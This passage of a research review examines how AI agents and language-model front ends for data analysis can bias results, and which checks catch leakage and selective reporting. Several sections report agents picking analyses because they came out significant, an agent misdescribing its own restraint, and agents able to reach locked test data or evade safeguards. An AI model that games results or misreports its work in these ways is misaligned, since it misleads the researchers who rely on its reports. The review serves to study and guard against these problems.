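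Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then selected one of the 100 for its report. In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round but interpreted them differently. An agent with the anti-immigration belief took a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support. An agent with the pro-immigration belief saw essentially the same association, suspected that differences between countries had caused it, and adjusted for them next. Both responses are reasonable, but over several rounds they led to different models, and the final selection widened the gap further.

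This procedure may explain much of the conflict with Alizadeh and colleagues. Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of looking at results and then a single choice, which gives a belief many chances to influence the analysis. They also compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. A gap between opposites is easier to detect with about 20 runs per group. The choice between averaging all models and reporting one can't be the whole explanation, because the averages in the later rounds diverged too.

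Miao and colleagues also used older language models than the other study did. They ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and repeated it with GPT-5.4. Newer models might be less influenced by a stated belief, but no study has compared old and new models under the same procedure.

Specifying exactly what to estimate (the estimand) doesn't seem to be enough to keep expectations from affecting the results, though it is useful for other reasons. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and found only a modest effect of expectations, but Miao and colleagues still saw similar gaps when they fixed it in advance.

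### When only the wording is free

Balani and Panda isolated the last step by giving a language model finished statistics and asking it to explain them. They paired each of four summaries of results with each of four instructions and collected 30 responses for each combination. The table shows how often an AI judge decided that a response had drawn the wrong conclusion from the numbers.

| What the numbers showed | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to find support | Asked for harsh criticism |
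|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The result for harsh criticism suggests that a scientist who asks for it to guard against flattery might end up dismissing a real effect. But the instruction also told the model to look only for weaknesses, which partly explains the one-sided answer.

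The 100% figure is stranger. The model usually claimed that the small study gave credible evidence of no effect, when the data were too limited to show whether there was one. A user hoping for good news would be unlikely to want that answer.

Tone changed more often than substance. When the model was asked for harsh criticism, its tone shifted in at least 83% of responses to each summary, including the one with another explanation for the effect. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which this kind of data almost entirely blocked changes in both tone and substance.

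The scoring is also inconsistent. The judge was supposed to record a "tone-only" change when the factual conclusion remained correct, but it recorded one for all 30 harsh responses about the real effect and marked 29 of them as factually wrong. The paper also doesn't name the model it tested. The results are reasonable evidence that instructions can distort a report without changing the numbers, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

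### What many cheap runs can reveal

Coordinating dozens of human teams to analyze the same question can take months or years. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. This low cost makes selective reporting easier, but a researcher who looks at all the results, instead of only the best one, can also see how much the result depends on the analysis.

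For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that passed AI review. The estimated effect was negative in 71% and positive in most of the rest. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. A paper that reported one analysis with its usual margin of error would therefore have greatly understated the uncertainty.

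They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have done:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

An m-value is like a p-value, but it reflects how a result might vary across new analyses of the same data, rather than across new data with the same analysis. One human analysis of the immigration surveys had a very small p-value, with an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero, but its m-value was only 0.03. Of all the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical draws from the agents' analyses.

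Miao and colleagues regard this excess as consistent with selective reporting by people. It might also reflect a difference in methods, since about 20% of the human analyses used methods that no agent used. An unusual result can come from an expert who noticed something the agents missed.

Gunsilius and colleagues use repetition to find out whether an agent chose an analysis because of its result. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and calculate

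λ = how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable ÷ how often it picks it overall

A λ of 1 means that the result made no difference to the choice of analysis. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, λ was nearly 2 for GPT-6.1-Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. In another test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when it was significant, so an agent's description of its own restraint is poor evidence of how it behaved. In simulations, using λ to correct the p-values brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%. The method assumes that nobody revises the prompt after seeing results, but many scientists would naturally do so.

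Repeated runs can also make a result more credible. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them decide whatever it left unspecified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the team's unstated choices had mattered little.

A narrow spread of results is weaker evidence that a finding is robust when all the runs come from one agent. Alizadeh and colleagues scored the overlap in decisions between pairs of analyses on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.70 for two Codex analyses and about 0.45 for two human ones. Codex runs could therefore agree because they make similar decisions, even if the finding is fragile. Cui and Alexander recommend running any analysis with models from at least two providers. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the Claude Code and Codex analyses also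 resembled each other more than either resembled the human ones.

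## Do researchers notice when the system has chosen wrongly?

A researcher who runs a front end once has no second result to compare with the first. They must judge the conclusion from the report that explains it and their own sense of whether it is sound.

Overconfidence can arise in the system, its report or the researcher. For the sepsis question, the system might give its conclusion 90% confidence when conclusions rated that highly are right far less often. The report might give an AUROC of 0.89 without mentioning that another reading of the sepsis definition would have changed it. The researcher might read the summary, find it sensible and believe they have checked the pipeline. Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. A system with accurate confidence estimates can still leave a choice out of its report, and a complete report doesn't help a researcher who only skims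 it.

### How often is the system right when it claims to be sure?

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. Suppose a system claims 90% confidence in each of 50 analyses, and people who know the correct answers find that 33 are right. The success rate is 33 ÷ 50 = 66%, so the gap is

90 − 66 = 24 percentage points.

A well-calibrated system would get about 45 right, and would almost never get as few as 33 by chance. The size of the gap is less certain because, with only 50 analyses, the system's long-run success rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 79%. That puts the gap between 11 and 37 percentage points.

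Good calibration isn't enough to show a researcher which analyses to recheck. A system that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which analyses are wrong. Another system might report 95% confidence for its correct analyses and 85% for its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a researcher could find every mistake by rechecking the analyses rated at 85%. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems need to monitor their own errors, uses "sensitivity" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It treats bias separately and warns that a single score can confuse the two. It also cites a theoretical result that a classifier can detect its errors accurately and still perform worse overall if it can't replace the wrong labels with better ones.

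Calibration is hard to measure in real research because nobody knows the right answers yet, but in simulated data the answers are known. In simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, where every significant finding was false, even the best agent had a false-alarm rate of 54% instead of the promised 5%.

Part of the overconfidence comes from standard statistics. The usual cross-validation intervals that Roth tested were far too narrow even with no language model involved, so a front end that calculated one correctly would still make the researcher too confident. These results concern the figures printed in a report, not what an agent would say if asked how sure it was. An agent might print a small p-value but express doubt when questioned.

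### What can a correct report leave out?

A confidence interval normally covers the uncertainty from a limited sample, but not the much wider spread in results that Miao and colleagues found among acceptable analyses of the same data. A report can therefore make its findings seem far too certain even if every number in it is correct.

Researchers can also miss a choice that the report mentions if the wording doesn't present it as a choice, as when agents in the Ambig-DS tests named their target without inviting a correction. A busy reader is more likely to act on "You didn't specify the target, so I assumed val_1" than on "The model predicts val_1", which reads like a description of the task rather than a decision that is still open.

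### Why might a scientist feel they understand more than they do?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three mistaken beliefs:

- **The illusion of explanatory depth** is the belief that one understands a phenomenon more deeply than one does. In their illustration, a scientist has a model that predicts something with 97% accuracy and mistakes this for knowing why it happens.
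- **The illusion of exploratory breadth** is the belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **The illusion of objectivity** is the belief that a tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and developers.

In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri explains explanatory depth by saying that when one member of a community claims to know something, the others tend to assume that they know it too.

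The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | Support that Messeri and Crockett give |
|---|---|
| People trust AI more when a task seems objective, needs careful thought or comes with a heavy workload | Experiments |
| People mistake knowledge they can reach for knowledge they have | Experiments on internet searches, and on students who answered test questions with AI |
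| This mistake is larger for explanations than for facts or procedures | Experiments |
| Convenient methods change which questions researchers ask | An example: as online studies spread in social science, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour |
| Researchers fail to notice that their questions have narrowed | Argument only |
| AI tools reflect their developers and training data | Earlier research on bias |
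| Scientists regard the tools as objective | Statements in papers that propose using them |

The illusion of explanatory depth therefore has the best support, although applying the experiments to scientists who use a language-model front end is still an inference. The illusion of exploratory breadth has much less support. The evidence that AI narrows research is mixed, as the earlier comparison of publication studies showed, and a narrower literature wouldn't prove that scientists had failed to notice the narrowing.

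All scientists rely on expertise they lack, and a doctor who works with a statistician may also wrongly believe that she understands the analysis. Messeri and Crockett accept that such illusions of understanding are older than AI, but they consider AI riskier because people see it as more objective than a colleague, and because the same tools could spread the same errors through many fields at once.

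They also argue that better models won't solve the problem and could make it worse by inviting more trust. This seems too strong. A system that reliably flagged its own doubtful choices would leave scientists with fewer false beliefs, even if some ignored the warnings. The argument about trust is more convincing for a system that presents its good and bad decisions with equal confidence.

### Can analysts find a mistake when they are looking for one?

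In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check work by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python programs. Each participant checked one to four of ten analyses in about 40 minutes. Eight of the ten contained a real mistake by the tool, and the other two were correct.

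The study's conditions made errors easier to notice. The experimenters warned participants that the output might be wrong, let them practise on a faulty example, explained the purpose of each analysis and supplied the data from every intermediate step. A scientist using a front end at work may have none of this help.

One task was to count the items bought in November that customers had returned. Code Interpreter added up the units returned, when it should have counted distinct products. One participant looked through the original data, used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, and approved the result when it matched. The participant had checked whether the tool did what its explanation described, but not whether that was the right calculation.

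By a count of the study's tables, participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of 39 checks of faulty analyses. They noticed none in the other 11, one of which ended without a verdict. They also raised a possible problem in 6 of 13 checks of correct analyses, so a suspected problem was only a moderate sign that the analysis was wrong. Even when the analysis was wrong, the suspected problem wasn't necessarily the real mistake.

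In 41 of the 52 checks, participants started with the tool's explanation or code rather than the data, often using the tables for support. They turned mainly to the data in 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a problem but not yet confirmed it. Starting this way saves time when the explanation reveals the mistake, but it also lets the explanation shape what people expect to find.

Several participants caught mistakes by comparing the results with what they already knew. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many and went back to examine the procedure. A third noticed that a search for Nivea products had missed the brand "Nivea Men". Participants also tended to find mistakes faster when the tool's output included its assumptions. In a task about hotels, the output listed the assumption that a column called "2021"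 contained each hotel's rank in that year, and several people saw that this was wrong.

These results probably don't carry over directly to machine-learning pipelines. The tasks involved filtering, counting and averaging, so most of the mistakes were visible to someone who looked at the right table. But if a program makes the mistake of choosing its inputs before splitting the data, every value in every table may still be correct. Current systems should also make fewer mistakes on tasks this simple. Gu and colleagues still expect misunderstandings to persist with any model, because people word their requests ambiguously.

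### Can people tell how well they have done with AI?

Researchers who miss some mistakes could still compensate by knowing how far to trust their work. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, using 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

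In the first experiment, 246 people who took a test with AI answered 13.0 questions correctly on average but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly. Their bias, as estimated with a statistical model, was about twice that of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. This suggests that AI makes people more overconfident, but the groups came from different studies.

The second experiment recruited a comparison group of its own and promised both groups a bonus for accurate estimates.

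| Average result | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in answers that were right | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in answers that were wrong | 83 | 73 |

The difference in overconfidence disappeared. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 points and the average estimate by 3.5, so people judged the benefit of AI about right but were still as overconfident as people usually are. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. It is still better evidence than the first experiment, and it doesn't support the claim that AI itself makes people more overconfident.

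Both groups were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. The AUROC for confidence, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. A researcher who was this poor at spotting errors would gain little by rechecking only the results that felt doubtful.

The participants also did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65, so human review didn't improve the answers on average. People may have missed the system's mistakes, or corrected some and introduced others. In the first experiment, 59% described relying heavily on the system, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, while 22% described using it to check answers they had worked out themselves. Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear difference in how well these groups judged their scores.

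Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The 11,944 prompts in the first experiment averaged about 2.4 per question, so a minority of users probably sent many more. The researchers removed prompts that mostly copied the question, leaving only 3,074.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests why people might not question an AI's answer. A task that feels difficult normally prompts people to check their work, but an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling. The review describes this as a particular risk for novices. Because it was designed to collect negative effects, it can't show how often AI makes people more careful.

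*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports more favourable results from an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test worth up to six points. People in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points without AI and by 0.53 with ordinary AI help, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the law-school experiments, with an average AUROC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Using AI therefore does not always lead to overconfidence, which may depend heavily on the task.

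### Does expertise protect the researcher?

A front end mainly serves people who know their subject but not machine learning, so the two kinds of expertise need separate answers.

Subject knowledge helps most when a result contradicts something the expert already knows. The microbiologist who found the enzyme errors and the doctors who explained the asthma rule could each compare a specific claim with a fact they knew. An inflated AUROC cannot be checked this way. A doctor may know a great deal about sepsis but have no independent idea whether routine blood tests should predict it with an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.89.

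Programming skill seems to help less than one might expect, although the numbers are tiny. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the nine participants who were very comfortable with code noticed no problem in 4 of 18 checks of a faulty analysis, compared with 7 of 21 for the other participants, again by a count of the study's tables. This difference could easily be chance. Software engineers who treated the task as a code review could confirm that the code worked and still miss that it answered a different question.

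Experience with data appeared more useful than knowledge of a particular programming language. Some participants who had never used Python followed the steps by translating them into SQL, a language for querying databases. Others couldn't follow the code well enough to trust their own judgement, and two of them preferred to rely on the tool's explanation. A scientist who filters and combines tables in a spreadsheet may therefore be able to check part of a pipeline. But they wouldn't learn from this experience why it is wrong to choose the inputs before splitting the data, because that is a question of statistical method. Published cases of leakage show that even researchers who know machine learning make this kind of mistake.

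Familiarity with AI didn't prevent overconfidence either. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more (the correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments) but didn't score higher. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and participants may have overrated their knowledge of AI just as they overrated their scores. Even so, experience with chatbots seems to be a poor substitute for knowing how to check an analysis.

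Skill at the task itself normally improves self-assessment, because strong performers overestimate themselves less than weak ones. Fernandes and colleagues modelled this as

share of answers that are right = Φ(θ)

share the person thinks are right = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

θ is the person's skill, and Φ converts it into a share between 0 and 1. A positive b raises everybody's estimate. When σ is above 1, it pulls all the estimates towards one half, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones. In the second experiment, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the plausible range for the second figure included 1. Skilled people therefore had less of an advantage in judging their own performance when they used ChatGPT. This may be partly because most people took their answers from the same system, which left smaller differences in performance to detect. The paper's claim that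 the effect disappeared is slightly too strong, because among AI users the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers.

Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when researchers use AI for work within their own expertise, such as code they could write themselves with enough time. They also cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their expertise, where they are less able to recognise a result that is too good to be true. The people who gain most from a language-model front end are often the least able to check what it has done.

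### Do people who delegate the work stop learning how to check it?

A researcher could gain the missing expertise by building pipelines, but a front end removes much of that practice. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics by 48%, but those students did 17% worse in exams than a control group. In other randomised trials, people who had worked with AI for only a few minutes did worse and gave up sooner when they had to continue without it.

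In a small randomised trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards. Among them, people who asked for explanations or questioned the assistant about concepts kept more of what they had learned than those who handed over the whole task. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who kept more may simply have been more interested in learning.

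Delegation doesn't always reduce learning. In one randomised experiment, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but later wrote better letters without it. Learners can imitate a good letter because most of what makes it good is visible on the page. It is much harder to tell from a finished pipeline why somebody split the data by patient or rejected a convenient column. A scientist could learn the reasons by asking the front end, provided its explanation is correct and the scientist knows there was a choice to ask about.

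## Which checks catch which errors?

A scientist who can't judge a pipeline by reading its code can still check it in other ways. Some checks require only a page of plain writing or a spreadsheet, while others require a colleague with separate data. Several work only if the scientist sets them up before the language model starts building the pipeline.

### Before the run

Michael Lones, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University, advises people to ask whether they need generative AI at all. His tutorial, *Pitfalls and risks of generative AI in machine learning* (2026), covers using it within pipelines, to design them, to generate synthetic data and to analyse results. A front end designs the pipeline and usually analyses the results. Lones warns in Heriot-Watt University's *Study warns cost-cutting use of generative AI could increase cyber-attack risks* that several uses in one system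 can interact unpredictably, and he advises against making systems very complex where mistakes would affect people's lives or livelihoods.

Cohen reports in *Generative AI increases risks of cyberattacks and data leaks* that Lones also wants developers to review generated code by hand and document exactly where they used generative AI. Lones's own summary, *GenAI in machine learning*, adds that a provider can update a model and change its behavior without notice. The advice is sensible, but the tutorial reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how many errors the advice prevents. Reviewing code by hand is also hardest for people who chose a front end because they can't program.

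Those people can write a definition of the task in ordinary language. For the sepsis question, it would state which patients the claim is about, what counts as sepsis, when the model predicts, what a doctor knows at that moment, and what the hospital will do with the prediction. The front end can draft the definition, but the researcher should correct and approve it before any code exists.

Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the REFORMS checklist, which has 32 items in eight modules. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it mainly for reporting finished studies, but they expect it to help with planning too. One item has authors define the outcome and note how it might differ from what they care about, as when a study uses grades to stand for academic performance. Another has them explain why the study needs machine learning. A predictive model suits the question "How accurately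 can we predict who will become depressed?", but "What is the relationship between household income and depression?" calls for an estimate of that relationship. A third item has authors justify every input. A doctor who had to justify using antibiotic orders to predict infection would probably notice that doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect one.

Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose above 75%, although sharing remained optional. This increase doesn't show that the papers had fewer errors. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) objects that checklists, including REFORMS, did not keep results affected by data leakage out of a later analysis of brain-imaging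 studies. This is a harsh test of REFORMS, which dates only from 2023 and can't help authors who never filled it in. A bigger worry for front ends is that a language model can fill in all 32 answers within seconds, so the checklist would look complete even if nobody had thought about the antibiotics.

A registered analysis plan, or preregistration, is a dated document that commits researchers to their hypotheses, exclusions, outcomes and tests before they collect data. It guards against p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, give the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, whose claims included that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often re-analysed and selectively reported its data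 until effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

For a machine-learning pipeline, the plan would fix the target, the split, the metric, the number of models and the rule for choosing one. Readers could then see if the front end had switched metrics or reported the best of 50 attempts. But if the plan uses cost as the measure of medical need, it records when that mistake was made without catching it. And if the data already exist, as hospital records do, nobody can be sure that the researcher hadn't analysed them before writing the plan.

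### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Language models add another way around a plan. Once a company has released a model, a researcher can try prompts on it privately, then register the one that gave the desired result. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the analysis for a model that nobody can use yet:

1. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models.
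2. The researcher registers the whole procedure, along with a list of model families that would qualify and a rule for choosing among new releases.
3. The researcher waits for a company to release a qualifying model.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

Researchers can tune a prompt only on a model they can run. Wording that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails on the next one, and by then the researcher can no longer change it. The rule in step 2 has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could try several new models and keep the one whose answer they like best.

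Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two labelling tasks in which they knew that there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before the public had access to capable chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers combined 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with 11 sets of prompts and settings. They recorded a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then calculated

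mitigation rate = false effects that vanished on the next model ÷ false effects with a next model to test

The rate was 74% (17/23) for the reviews and 73% (32/44) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

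These rates look less impressive next to a baseline. By a count of the published results, only 44 of the 184 usable combinations in the diary task crossed the 53% line, so 76% stayed below it. A mitigation rate of 73% is therefore about what one would expect if a false effect on one model gave no information about whether the next model would produce one. That supports the claim that prompt tuning rarely carries over, but it also means the next model still produced a false effect about a quarter of the time. The 53% line was also lenient. Thomas and colleagues give 59% as the level for statistical significance, and only 2 of the 44 false effects reached it.

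The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model. The wait is also short, with a median of 10 days from a random registration date to the next release. Waiting without registering would give less protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect with at least one combination. A dishonest researcher could secretly register many prompts and report only one, although some registries flag near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public.

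If a front end used a language model to read doctors' notes and label suspected infections, the sepsis researcher could apply this protocol directly. Thomas and colleagues suggest building it into autonomous research systems too, but they tested models only on labelling text with one of two answers. A new model that designs the whole pipeline might clean the data differently or pick another algorithm. If a finding then disappeared, the researcher would struggle to tell whether it was false or the new model had analysed something else.

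### During the run

A locked test set prevents the system from using test data during development, which a plan can only forbid. Before the front end sees any data, a colleague stores some patients' records where the system can't reach them. The front end delivers a finished program, and the colleague runs it once on those records. A folder named "test" on the same computer offers little protection, because an agent that can run code can usually open it. The colleague also has to withhold the score until the work is over, which the organisers of the DREAM challenges did not do on most tasks.

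Locking away the test patients' data stops the front end from using it to choose features, copying rare cases into both the training and test sets, or picking a model by its test score. It doesn't stop a model from using antibiotic orders, because those are in the test patients' records too. Each patient's admissions stay in the same set only if the colleague who splits the data does so by patient.

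Software can enforce part of the rule when no colleague is available. Roth describes a set of eight commands that make some kinds of leakage impossible to write. The program splits the data first and only trains on data from that split. Users can score models on the validation set as often as they like, but can score only one on the test set. A second attempt produces an error. Roth argues that language models particularly need these limits because they learned from code in which people reused the test set. But an agent could still get around them by starting a new session with a fresh split or altering the data before splitting, and the program can't detect a column that contains the target under another name. Roth has not yet tested whether people make fewer errors with the program.

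The other safeguard during the run is a complete log of every prompt, the exact model version, every file the system opened, all the code it ran and every result, including those it discarded. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because the agent's own summary may omit the step that matters. Logs can reveal invented data, abandoned experiments and a change of metric. In tests by Luo and colleagues, they raised the share of an auditor's verdicts that were correct from about half to 74%. But logs prevent errors only if somebody reads them, and even a reader may miss a poorly chosen target, because a line of code that sets the target to "total_cost" looks ordinary.

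### Shuffling the answers

After the run, a researcher can test the pipeline on data that contain nothing to find. The shuffled-label test works like this:

1. Attach the correct outcome (sepsis or no sepsis) to every patient.
2. Shuffle the outcomes at random, so that each patient gets somebody else's.
3. Rerun everything else, including cleaning, feature selection, splitting, training and evaluation.
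4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the scores.

The blood tests now have no relation to the outcomes, so a sound pipeline should do no better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.5. Accuracy would be confusing here because, if 2.9% of patients have sepsis, a program that always answers "no sepsis" is right 97.1% of the time.

The textbook example with 50 samples and 5,000 random features shows how shuffling the classes exposes feature selection done before the split. The classes in that example were already unrelated to the features, so shuffling them produces another dataset of the same kind. The faulty program again selects features that happen to match the shuffled classes and reports an error of about 3%, while the correct program reports about 50%. Shuffling removes any real relation between the features and the classes, so the 3% error must come from a fault in the procedure.

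The shuffling test can catch leakage from feature selection only if the program shuffles the outcomes before it selects features. If it selects features using the real outcomes and shuffles afterwards, those features have no relation to the shuffled outcomes, so the score falls to chance and the faulty pipeline passes. The same error occurs whenever a ready-made shuffling function receives data whose features have already been selected.

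One shuffle is rarely enough. With 100 test patients, half of them with the disease, the standard error of the accuracy from guessing is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A single shuffled run that scores 58% is therefore unsurprising. But the average of 50 shuffled runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points (5 ÷ √50), so an average of 58% would be strong evidence of a fault.

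The antibiotic feature passes this test easily. Suppose that 30% of the patients with an antibiotic order have sepsis, compared with 1% of the others and 2.9% overall. A model can exploit that difference in the real data. After shuffling,

P(sepsis | antibiotics ordered) ≈ P(sepsis | no antibiotics ordered) ≈ 2.9%

Shuffling the labels exposes procedures that create a pattern where none exists. It does not catch a sepsis model that relies on antibiotic orders. After shuffling, the orders no longer predict sepsis, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 as it should. The link between antibiotics and sepsis is real, and only the purpose of the study makes it illegitimate to use. A model that predicts cost instead of medical need would pass the test for the same reason.

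A test with shuffled outcomes can catch or miss leakage from repeat admissions, depending on how the researcher shuffles the outcomes. If the researcher shuffles row by row, two admissions of one patient usually get unrelated outcomes, and the test misses the leak. If both admissions get the same shuffled outcome, a model that can identify the patient will still score above chance, which reveals the leak.

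When an agent writes the pipeline, the final program may contain only the winner of a long search. Suppose the agent tried 40 analyses and kept the one with the best test score. The surviving program has no trace of the other 39, so it will score at chance on shuffled data even if the search inflated its original score. To test the search itself, the researcher has to give the shuffled data to the agent in a new session, with the original prompt. This takes no programming if the outcome is already a column in a spreadsheet. Gunsilius and colleagues ran a similar test in simulations, and agents regularly reported effects that did not exist. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for 100 fitted models. At that price, repeating a search of that size 20 times would cost about $34.

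### Baselines, other hospitals and alternative analyses

A simple baseline is among the easiest checks to run. The sepsis researcher could ask for a logistic regression with age and a few common blood tests. An elaborate model that barely beats this baseline has added little. If it does much better, the researcher should look for a leak before trusting the result, as the corrected studies of civil war suggest. The comparison fails when both models receive the same bad input, because both then look excellent. Training a separate model on each column can help by showing, for example, that antibiotic orders alone predict sepsis almost as well as the full pipeline, though somebody still has to recognise why that is a problem.

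Testing a model on data from another site is a stronger check of whether its result holds more widely. It exposes a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital, and usually one whose score came from luck, duplicate patients or selecting features before splitting the data. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the second hospital may treat different patients.

A model can do well on data from elsewhere even if its target is wrong. The maker of the care-programme software found the same racial bias in its own data, because insurers everywhere record cost rather than need. Similarly, most hospitals record antibiotic orders, so a model that relies on these orders could do well at all of those hospitals. For this check, the researcher needs a partner with comparable records. The partner should also compute the score, because otherwise the front end could adjust the model to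 the second hospital as well.

Reporting many analyses together shows how much a conclusion depends on one defensible choice. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers also choose which alternatives to run, so they can pick a set that agrees. Registering the list of alternatives beforehand would reduce that freedom. The check still can't detect an error that all the analyses share. For example, 4,000 analyses that all use antibiotic orders would agree because they share the same error.

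### Can a second model do the review?

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* reports an encouraging case in which six models found a flaw in a 2021 paper on recognising gestures from drone video. The paper claimed about 99% accuracy, but it used footage of only six people and apparently split the samples at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, so the same people appeared in both sets. Domonkos Varga gave the paper to the models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All six concluded that the two sets were not independent, citing clues such as training and test curves that rose together.

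Varga tested the models on only one paper, which had a well-known kind of fault. The experiment included no sound papers, so it can't show how often the models would have reported a fault in a good study. Critiques of the paper already existed and may have been in the models' training data. The prompt also asked whether the results were free of leakage, and a scientist who asked only "Is this a good paper?" might have got a less useful answer.

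*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) checks scientific Python code for 66 kinds of mistake. A large model wrote the questions for these checks in advance, and a small model on the researcher's own computer answers them for each file. The tool was right 97.7% of the time on tests made for it, but did much worse on notebooks in which people had marked data leakage by hand.

| Kind of leakage | Share of real cases found | Share of warnings that were right |
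|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing with the test data included | 100% | 65% |
| Repeated use of the test set | 18% | 80% |
| Overlap between training and test data | None | No correct warnings |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 54% of the tool's warnings to be valid on code from published papers that Samsonau hadn't used to refine the tool. A larger model might do better, since Samsonau deliberately chose a very small one. For now, a researcher could use such a tool to list lines to discuss with a statistician, but an empty list would be little evidence that the code is correct.

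Programs without a language model are currently more precise than those with one on the few faults they cover. Yang and colleagues' tool was right 92.9% of the time on three types of leakage. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a code editor extension that checks notebooks for the same three types and can suggest corrections. Neither kind of program has information about when a hospital orders antibiotics.

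The researcher could at least use a second language model to raise that question. They might give it the task definition and the list of inputs, then ask which inputs a doctor would not have at the time of prediction and how the target could differ from the real goal. This would probably produce many of the standard objections, but the researcher would have to decide which ones apply to this hospital. Passing a review also doesn't show that an analysis's conclusion is correct, since the analyses that passed the AI auditor of Bertran and colleagues still disagreed with one another.

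### What do journals and funders require?

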